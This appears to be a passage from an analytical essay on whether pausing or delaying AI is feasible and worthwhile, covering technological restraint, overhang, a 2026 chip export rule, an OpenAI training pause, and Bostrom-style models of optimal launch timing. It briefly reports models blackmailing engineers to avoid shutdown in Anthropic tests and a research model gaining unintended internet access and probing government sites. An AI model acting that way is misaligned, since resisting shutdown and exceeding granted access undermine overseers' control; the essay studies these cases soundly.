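The comparison of civilisations is also weaker than it looks. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but he replies that people can push a wheelbarrow and that the Incas had llamas. In the second century BC, the ancient Greeks built a geared device for predicting the movements of the sky, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century. These examples show that a technology can be possible for more than a thousand years without coming into use, though they don't show that AI would be delayed too, because these societies had nothing like today's competition between laboratories.

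### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. The Roslin Institute cloned a sheep from an adult cell thirty years ago, and a team in Shanghai reported cloning monkeys in 2018, but no case of a cloned human has been confirmed. They reply that human cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is too short a test.

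The point about advantage is a good one, because a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than twenty years for the children to grow up, whereas an AI can start work as soon as its training is finished. Cloning also fails so often that many doctors would refuse to try it on people even if it were legal. But the objection that one generation is too short a test only helps predictions about the very long run. If governments held back AGI for as long as they have held back human cloning, it would not arrive before 2056, whereas Alexander gives it a 75% chance of existing by 2045.

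Besides cloning, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists other technologies that seem valuable but have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. Her list draws partly on cases of technological restraint collected by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. It includes nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and the editing of human embryos, for which a Chinese scientist went to prison. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although infections kill about 500,000 people a year.

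Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Most deaths from strep A occur in poor countries, so the companies that could have developed a vaccine had little to gain from one. The record of restraint is strongest for technologies that nobody expected to bring wealth or victory in war.

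#### Which advantages count?

Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power is a poor test because countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead. They prefer the example of nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which several countries built despite efforts to stop them. The history of these weapons supports both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. Treaties and pressure probably kept many governments from getting the bomb, though they did not keep it from existing. A similar result for AI might be good enough if the worry is how many countries can use AI in war, but not if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a disaster.

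Drago objects that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. If people never build some technology, defenders of the position can say that the technology's advantage must not have been decisive. Grace, on the other side, has a similar problem because she lists biological and chemical weapons among the technologies that people have held back, then adds that they may not be useful. Judging a technology's advantage before knowing whether people built it avoids both problems. Most people on both sides expect the advantage from advanced AI to be very large. Human cloning is therefore weak evidence that a ban on AI would last, and nuclear weapons are probably the closest comparison.

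Drago argues for steering technology rather than banning it. He thinks people can do this by paying for the better version early, as governments did when they subsidised solar and wind power before either could compete with coal. He expects workers to pay for AI that keeps them employable. Barnett and colleagues doubt that such tools can compete for long. They argue that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Solar power succeeded because it eventually became cheap, and Drago's alternative would have to become cheap too.

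Another reply to Mechanize is that countries may get better at cooperating, so a ban that would fail today could succeed later. Sceptics answer that this could take a century or more, and AI will probably arrive sooner. A limited agreement might still help by delaying AI long enough for governments to negotiate a stronger one. Grace makes a similar point about public opinion, which can change quickly. She writes that a one-year delay might give people a decent chance of changing their minds and agreeing to a longer one.

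### When rivals have a reason to stop

Mechanize's argument relies on the claim that a country that refuses AI will fall behind competitors that adopt it. Grace tests this reasoning with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit building a weapon. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses only the 1 unit it spent. Building is better whatever the other player does, because it yields 9 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the other does.

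Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that everything is destroyed. In that case, both players lose their 10 units, and builders also lose what they spent.

| Choices | Payoff to you | When *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 |
| Both build | −1 − 10*p* | −6 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 |

Grace works through the case in which *p* is 50%. Each player then does best by copying the other, so both will stop if each trusts the other to. With the same payoffs, if *p* is below 45%, building is better whatever the other player does, as Mechanize assumes. If *p* is above 90%, building is worse, even if the other player builds.

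The game's payoffs are invented, so these percentages are not estimates for real governments. But the game does show that the pressure to race depends on how dangerous the players believe the technology is. In September 2026, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump considers fears about AI overblown. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. The same week, he had agreed with President Xi to share information about AI's dangers. If that information convinced both leaders that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, a ban that now looks impossible could come to suit them both.

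### How a pause can lose part of its delay

Even a pause that everyone obeys may delay AI by less than its own length. Suppose governments ban the training of more powerful models for two years and then lift the ban completely:

1. Companies stop training more powerful models, so the best AI stays about where it was.
2. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, and researchers keep finding better algorithms.
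3. When the ban ends, companies use all of these improvements in their next models at once.
4. AI then improves faster than usual until it has made up some or all of the lost ground.

The unused improvements are called an overhang. How much of the delay they cancel depends on what the pause leaves running. Let *P* be the length of the pause and *s* the share of normal progress that comes from things that continue during it. Those things store up *s* × *P* years' worth of progress, so the delay that remains is

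*P* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms, a quarter from better chips and a quarter from spending more money on each model. The table shows how much of the delay from a two-year pause would remain if companies could immediately use everything they had stored up.

| What continues during the pause | Share of progress that continues | Delay that remains |
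|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2 years |
| Better chips | 25% | 18 months |
| Better chips and algorithms | 75% | 6 months |
| Better chips and algorithms, and companies save their money for later | 100% | None |

#### The search for past examples

In December 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for the same effect in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the search. A clear example would show steady improvement, then a halt with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend.

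The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved factories to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft, though private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years. It never quite returned to the old trend, and then stalled again. Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up more completely, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three changes at once.

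The article suggests three reasons why overhang is rare. Temporary bans tend to be followed by more rules. In 1974 scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments resumed under strict guidelines after a conference the following year, and the regulations are still tighter than before the halt. A ban drives away investors and students, who may not return when it ends. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve their products if one of their biggest customers had to stop buying.

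A reader's comment on the AI Impacts article raises the main objection, which is that AI's bottleneck may be computing power. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause, because companies would still buy chips to run the models they already had. In many other fields, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban. The article's search also can't show how often overhang follows a pause, because it doesn't count how many technologies had an outside pause that later ended completely. The article concludes that overhang after an AI pause is plausible but not the most likely result, and this seems right.

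#### What a pause would have to cover

To avoid an overhang altogether, governments would have to stop progress in chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. Chip production is easy to spot because it takes huge factories, but research on algorithms is much harder to police because a researcher can often test an idea on a small model. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train an AGI, a limit on large training runs would not cover the most important research.

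Governments could also lift the limit slowly, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double each year after the pause. Companies could not then immediately use everything they had stored up, but they could still use better algorithms within the limit, so some of the sudden jump would remain.

### The November 2026 chip rule

American chip controls slow particular companies rather than pause the whole field. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, says a new rule should keep companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

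Under the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, sellers have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The threshold is equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres that work together as one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

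A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources on how it could affect Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. At one release a year, a level of AI four releases away would take Moonshot four years to reach instead of two. This is a worst-case forecast from people who may hope to influence the policy, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

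A second Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The new rule could push the release into 2027, though one source blamed part of the existing delay on American companies getting better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The company says a new design makes this model as good as models three or four times its size. If that is true, better algorithms have already made up for some of the missing chips. Chinese companies could also switch to chips made in China, and if those became good enough, the American rule would have much less effect.

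Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a struggle for economic and military advantage, in which a lead of a year or two could be worth a great deal. The rule isn't meant to prevent AGI forever. Because the aim is a lead over rivals, the delay to Moonshot is a poor guide to any delay in AI as a whole. If an American company would have built AGI first anyway, slowing its Chinese rivals won't change the date, and might even remove some of the pressure to hurry.

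### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company's safeguards now include training its leading models without live internet access and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

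An eleven-day pause at one company can hardly have changed the date of AGI. OpenAI's researchers presumably kept having ideas during the pause, so the company may have made up some of the lost time afterwards. But according to Condon, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. A sensible test of such a pause is whether the safeguards work. Its length matters mainly because there has to be enough time to install them.

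A company that pauses alone also gives its competitors time to catch up, which limits how long it can wait. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui notes that the rivals may find it hard to agree. Altman's proposal resembles the middle case in Grace's game, where each player is willing to stop as long as the others do.

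### When delay is the aim

Many people who support a ban or a pause want to gain time, so the objection that it only delays AI doesn't count against their position. Grace accepts that people probably won't avoid AGI forever and that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years. She still thinks this could be worth it, because safety research and policy work would continue and relations between governments might improve. She suspects that people who call delay futile are treating any temporary delay as equivalent to none.

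How a change happens can matter as much as whether it happens. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a writer who largely agrees that technology shapes society, compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also responds to Mechanize's image of a stream running into a valley by pointing out that some of the world's water has been frozen for more than a million years.

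People who want AI sooner can accept all of this and still oppose a pause, because delay also harms people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. *Water Above the Ocean* takes this harm seriously and supports faster adoption of life-saving technology such as self-driving cars. A temporary ban could also last much longer than its supporters intended, since the coalition that passed it would still be there when it came up for renewal.

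This is a stronger argument against a pause than inevitability, but Barnett and colleagues give it only a few sentences at the end of their essay. It requires supporters of delay to show that the extra time would reduce the danger from AI by enough to justify the delay.

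## When does extra time make AI safer?

Extra time makes people safer overall only if launch risk falls by more than the background risk that builds up in the meantime. Launch risk is the danger people incur once, when they put a powerful AI system to use, and safety work can lower it in advance. Background risk builds up with each year of waiting, for example from nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which a safe and very capable AI might help to prevent. Some writers call these transition risk and state risk.

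### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a chance *p* of killing everyone, and that safety work reduces this risk by a fraction *s* each year. Each year there is also a chance *m* that some other disaster kills everyone first. If the launch goes well, the AI ends the risk of other disasters, and the only aim is to reach that point.

Let *P* be the launch risk at some later moment. Waiting another year then has a benefit and a cost:

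- Launch risk falls by *s* × *P*.
- A disaster may come first, with probability *m*. It would prevent a launch that had a 1 − *P* chance of going well, so the loss is *m* × (1 − *P*).

Waiting pays as long as *sP* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*), which means as long as

*P* > *m* / (*m* + *s*).

If launch risk falls continuously, it is *pe*^(−*st*) after *t* years, and it reaches this threshold after

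*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*)/*m*] years.

Three cases show how much depends on the rates. In each, launch risk starts at 20%.

If *s* is 10% and *m* is 0.2%, the threshold is 0.002/0.102, or about 2%, and launch risk takes about 23 years to fall that far. The chance that a disaster comes first is about 4.5%, but waiting still raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 94%.

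If *s* is still 10% but *m* is 2.5%, the threshold is 0.025/0.125 = 20%. Launch risk is already 20%, so the best time to launch is now. A yearly risk of 2.5% would be extremely high for human extinction, but a person with a constant 2.5% yearly risk of dying would live 40 more years on average, roughly what people alive today can expect. Fewer than 1% of people die in any one year because the risk is small in youth and rises with age. Someone who counts ordinary deaths as background risk will therefore want to launch much sooner than someone who counts only the end of humanity. This example is borderline, however, and if *s* were 20%, the threshold would drop to 11% and the best wait would be about three years.

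If *s* is zero, the threshold is 100% and waiting gains nothing. Launching would be the better choice under the rule even at a 99% risk, because a constant background risk will eventually kill everyone anyway. The result is strange because the model leaves out the value of the years, perhaps centuries, that people would live before the disaster.

An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), doesn't need a constant *s*. According to the summary in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. With the symbols above, the chance of a safe launch is 1 − *P* and grows by *sP* a year, so the condition is *sP*/(1 − *P*) = *m*, which gives the same threshold. But when *s* varies, looking only at this year's progress can mislead, because it may be worth waiting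 through two years of no progress if a large improvement will follow.

Binder's condition also shows why decision-makers may disagree even if they share the same evidence about AI: they may face different background risks. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed by a rival, and thinks a superintelligence would protect it, has a threshold of about 9% when *s* is 10%. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.2%, the threshold is 2%.

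The simple model leaves out a lot. It has one decision-maker, who knows both risks and can launch at any time. It treats every failure as equally bad, although some people fear outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent enslavement. It also assumes that people use the extra time for safety work and that any pause lasts.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on patients who will otherwise die of their disease. The patients are the people alive today, and he measures success by how many more years they can expect to live.

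He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

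(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so when *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the constant yearly death rate he assumes before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. If launch risk falls continuously at rate *r*, the formula in his appendix implies that waiting pays only while

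*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This is almost the simple rule with ordinary mortality as the background risk. The threshold is slightly lower because people get to live the years they spend waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a continuous rate of 0.105, the threshold is 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. The table gives the threshold and the best wait for several rates of safety progress.

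| Yearly fall in launch risk | Waiting pays only above | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait and get little extra safety in return. When it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. The longest waits are best when progress is moderate and the initial risk is high. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's table gives a best wait of 14 years if launch risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year. A reader who recalculated the table found that the correct figure is about 31 years.

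The best launch date also depends on how people value future years. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people value each year 3% less than the one before, because the distant centuries of extra life lose most of their value. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best time to launch is immediately. Adding the assumption that each additional year is worth a little less to someone who already has many brings the wait back up to about 13 months. These changes support Bostrom's advice not to pay too much attention to the exact numbers.

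In Bostrom's model, people won't keep postponing the launch, because launch risk falls while they wait. Another reader had wondered whether they would, since the people alive next year will also have decades left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years a year from now. Bostrom does see a danger of endless postponement in practice, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

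### Why a late pause might help most

In these models safety work proceeds at a constant speed, which Bostrom doubts will happen. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can run it in a restricted environment, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a pause to be most useful after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely.

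In one of his scenarios, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. Progress slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first. If launch risk is 20% when AGI arrives, pausing for the first 1.3 years reduces it to

20% × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 10.5%.

If risk fell by 5% a year before AGI, a pause of the same length then would reduce it only from 20% to about 18.7% (20% × 0.95^1.3). Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations and didn't measure them. A late pause would have no advantage if studying the finished system taught researchers no more than studying its predecessors.

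Bostrom's model can favour reaching AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, launch risk is now 20%, and safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year until then. If people could choose the speed of development, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that hurrying doesn't raise the initial risk or make the later pause harder to arrange.

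Competition makes the second assumption doubtful. A company that is ahead could use its lead to pause. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any such lead is currently a few months at most, much less than 1.3 years. However, he also warns that people may be unwilling to pause at the critical moment if an earlier pause seemed pointless.

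#### Letting tests decide

A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds tests to his model, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its launch risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to work on it longer if it keeps failing.

Such tests are good at spotting very dangerous systems but poor at telling fairly dangerous ones apart. Suppose a system's launch risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, and it passes three tests in a row. Ignoring any safety work between the tests, the odds that its risk is 10% become (0.9/0.2)³, or about 91 to 1. If the possible risks were 10% and 20%, the odds would be only (0.9/0.8)³, or about 1.4 to 1. By the simple rule, with a background risk of 0.2% and safety progress of 10% a year, people should keep working until launch risk falls to 2%, and three passes are far too few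 to show that it has.

#### If waiting itself becomes more or less dangerous

Background risk may also change around the time AGI arrives. AI that falls just short of AGI could make biological weapons easier to produce or raise the chance of a major war, which would favor a shorter pause. Better medicine would favor a longer one. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years to launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, and most people alive today could expect to see the launch.

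A critic in the online discussion complained that Bostrom concedes how much medical progress against ageing would change his results but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that such progress would make it best to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. He gave no probability, which is a real gap because the paper's conclusion depends on medical progress as well as safety progress, and the paper works through many rates of the latter.

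### Whose lives count?

The most disputed choice in Bostrom's paper is to count only people alive today. In earlier work he stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and a 2003 paper of his showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom postponing the analysis of future people to a later paper, because misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might kill everyone first.

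Häggström's other objections would hold even if future people didn't count. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but people also care about things like whether humanity outlives them. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He also notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A launch would expose everyone on Earth to the risk, and he thinks a solid majority of them should agree to it first. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

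Bostrom has answered similar criticisms in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by studying the parts separately. He doesn't claim that it is the right view or his own. On the question of who should decide, he points out that a patient decides whether to have surgery but may still want someone to analyse the risks. He also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

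These answers justify doing the calculation, but they don't address Häggström's worry that policymakers will treat it as advice. The comparison with surgery makes it easier for them to do so. A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

Another critic objected to the 97% figure by comparing a 97% chance of killing everyone with the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model values the two equally if launch risk means the expected share of people who die, a reading he allows in a footnote. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first looks even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, because it might leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point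 at which average life expectancy breaks even, and that calling it an acceptable risk would be misleading. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a technology develop, even if the same number of people die.

#### Adding future generations

Even a modest concern for future people can delay the best launch date by years. One commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, but launch risk at the end of the wait was about 6% instead of nearly 19%. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

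Someone who gives future generations full weight can go back to the simple rule and set *m* to the risk of extinction alone. If that risk is 0.2% a year, the rule gives a wait of 23 years. The deaths of people now alive still matter, but they are few compared with everyone who might live later.

The commenters also argued about what most people value. One pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover centuries and said that almost any politician would be horrified by the prospect of humanity dying out peacefully. Another replied that people are having fewer children and that greenhouse gas emissions keep rising. He also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants who were asked the plainest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Neither side showed how much of their own lives people would give up, and the model depends on that amount.

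People also disagree about how much would be lost if AI killed everyone and then built its own civilisation. Some utilitarians would say this depends on whether the civilisation's members were conscious and lived good lives. If they did, the future might keep much of its value, and the case for a very long delay would rest more on the deaths themselves. Others reply that nobody knows whether AI can be conscious, or that they want humanity in particular to survive.

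### What makes safety work go faster?

With a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.2%, raising *s* from 10% to 20% shortens the best wait from 23 years to 15 and cuts the launch risk that remains at the end of the wait from about 2% to 1%. People who disagree about whether to delay AI can therefore agree that faster safety work would be valuable.

Hiring more researchers is the obvious way to speed it up, but some of the work has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't fix a fault before they have found it, or learn whether a method lasts for two years in less than two years. Suppose a safety programme would take 12 years, of which three consist of steps that must follow one another and nine of work that people can divide among themselves. Four times as many researchers would finish it in

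3 + 9/4 = 5.25 years,

and even an unlimited number would need three. If the remaining time before AGI is shorter than that sequence, money can't make up for it, though a delay can.

AI may be able to do some of the research. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of AI models, and it considers the results an early sign that automating part of this training could soon be practical. But its tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and it didn't check whether the improvements would survive much more reinforcement learning on other tasks. If people can't tell real progress from answers that merely look convincing, adding AI researchers could increase the number of misleading answers as well as the amount of progress.

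#### Do early delays help?

Many people who doubt the value of early delays think that access to the right systems matters most. If governments had stopped companies from making computer chips for a year in 2003, AI would probably have arrived a year later and been no safer, because hardly anyone was working on AI safety then and nobody had a modern language model to study. On this view, a ban on training larger models can be particularly wasteful, because it keeps safety researchers from working with the systems they need.

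Others think that important groundwork can't wait for those systems. Experiments on today's best models only approximate superintelligence "from below", according to Reed's interview with a member of Resolution, a group that plans to supplement such experiments with theory. An experiment can show that a method works on an AI that people can still check, but whether it would work on one far more capable than they are is partly a theoretical question. Researchers can start on the theory now. Some work that must be done in sequence can also start before AGI exists, which would leave less to do during a short pause at the end.

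The simple rule shows how productive an early delay has to be. Rearranged, it says that waiting pays if

*s* > *m* × (1 − *P*) / *P*.

Suppose launch risk is 20%. Someone who counts only extinction, and so sets *m* to 0.2% a year, needs *s* to be more than 0.8% for a delay to be worthwhile. A year's groundwork that lowered launch risk from 20% to 19.8%, a relative reduction of 1%, would be enough. Someone who counts ordinary deaths, and so sets *m* to 2.5%, needs *s* to be more than 10%, which means lowering launch risk to below 18%. So two people could agree that early safety work achieves very little and still disagree about whether an early delay is worthwhile.

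Bostrom's assumption that researchers soon run out of easy gains may also be wrong. Suppose that a launch is safe only if researchers have solved four separate problems. Each has a 50% chance of being solved already, and the chance that it remains unsolved halves every ten years. The chance that all four are solved is

- 0.5⁴, or 6%, now;
- 0.75⁴, or 32%, after ten years;
- 0.875⁴, or 59%, after twenty years;
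- 0.9375⁴, or 77%, after thirty years.

Progress on each problem slows over time, but the second decade adds slightly more to the chance of a safe launch than the first. Launch risk falls by about 27% in the first decade, then by 39% of the remaining risk in the second and 45% of what is left in the third. If safety is like this, the results of a short pause are a poor guide to what a long one could achieve.

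How much extra time helps also depends on what causes the delay. If AGI is late because chips are scarce, researchers can use the extra years to study systems much like the eventual AGI. If it is late because it needs a new paradigm, their work on LLMs may not apply to it, so the extra time is probably less useful, except for theory and other work that doesn't depend on how the AI is built.

### Does safety training carry over?

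No one has measured *s*. Some of the evidence about it comes from alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The better this training carries over to new situations, the more useful work on present systems is likely to be for later ones.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies fictional workplace dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this kind of behaviour in older versions of Claude. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's scores on the test but not on separate audits. Other training carried over much better. When the researchers taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even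 though the dilemmas in training were faced by people and not by the AI. It also helped to train on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

These results come from older models, and they don't show how well any of the methods would work on a system much more capable than people.

If safety training carries over poorly to the situations that matter, progress will look faster than it is. Suppose launch risk starts at 20% and developers' tests suggest it is falling by 10% a year, but only a fifth of that improvement carries over, so the risk really falls by only 2% a year. With a background risk of 0.2%, the developers would launch after 23 years, believing the risk was down to 2% when it was really about 13%.

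If they knew the real rate, their best plan would depend on which deaths they counted. If they counted only extinction, they should wait about 39 years, until launch risk reached 9%. If they also counted ordinary deaths, with *m* at 2.5%, they should launch immediately, because the threshold would be 56% and safety work would be too slow to justify the lives lost while waiting. Evidence that safety training works badly can therefore strengthen the case for a long delay for someone who counts only extinction, and remove it for someone who also counts ordinary deaths.

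## If AI is delayed, is there still reason to prepare now?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable, he writes, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

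Russell argues that when to start work on a danger depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. Starting early would also make the job easier. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it roughly 3,000 km off course in ten years, but only 300 km in one.

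In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines aliens emailing humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and getting an out-of-office reply. In *Stuart Russell*, a 2023 TIME profile, Henshall reports that Russell had come to think AI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe, but that he was encouraged that governments had begun to listen.

Both comparisons leave out a reason to wait. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will work, so people who start early may prepare for the wrong thing. The asteroid doesn't raise this problem, because astronomers could measure its path and it would still be the same object in 2069.

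### How likely does the danger have to be?

Chalmers was replying to critics when he said that a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion this century justifies a hundred people thinking about it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned about dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another matters more. If a hundred people thought about an intelligence explosion, there would still be thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

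Some invented figures show why a 1% chance might be enough. Suppose the hundred people cost $20 million a year, or $2 billion over a century. If an intelligence explosion happens, their work lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 80,000,

at a cost of $25,000 each. That would be very good value, but nobody can measure the 0.1 points, and if the work made no difference, the money would be wasted. Well over a hundred people now work on AI safety, so Chalmers's argument doesn't tell us whether thousands more should join them.

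The case for a larger effort is stronger if AI could come within a few decades. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" forecasts thought advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing because safety research and international agreements could take decades. People with "long" forecasts saw no evidence that it would come within 30 years and thought preparation would be a waste of time. By 2025, the forecasts of industry leaders and well-known sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years, and many sceptics now expect advanced AI about as soon as people with "short" forecasts used to.

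Toner's description may not apply outside the AI field. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of her essay, a commenter reports that a room of computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs, and answered "not in our lifetimes". The disagreement may come from physicists knowing too little about recent AI or from AI researchers knowing too little about physics. Either way, someone who expects AI in 15 years can't use the old argument that it is too far away to prepare for.

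### Compare the lead time with the chance of early arrival

The decision to start on a safety measure should depend on the chance that AI will arrive before the measure is ready. The median forecast can be a misleading guide to that chance. Two forecasters might both give a median of 20 years, though one is certain that AGI will take between 15 and 25 years and the other is much less sure. If a measure takes five years, the first forecaster sees no chance that AGI will arrive before the measure is ready, but the second may see a substantial chance.

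If uncertainty about the wait for AI has the form that Lindy's Law describes, the chance that AI arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the median wait. The second forecaster, with a median wait of 20 years, therefore has a 5/25, or 20%, chance of seeing AI within five years. Lindy's Law gives a median wait of nine years for an idea as big as the transformer, which raises the chance to 5/14, or 36%. With a median of fifty years, it is 5/55, or 9%.

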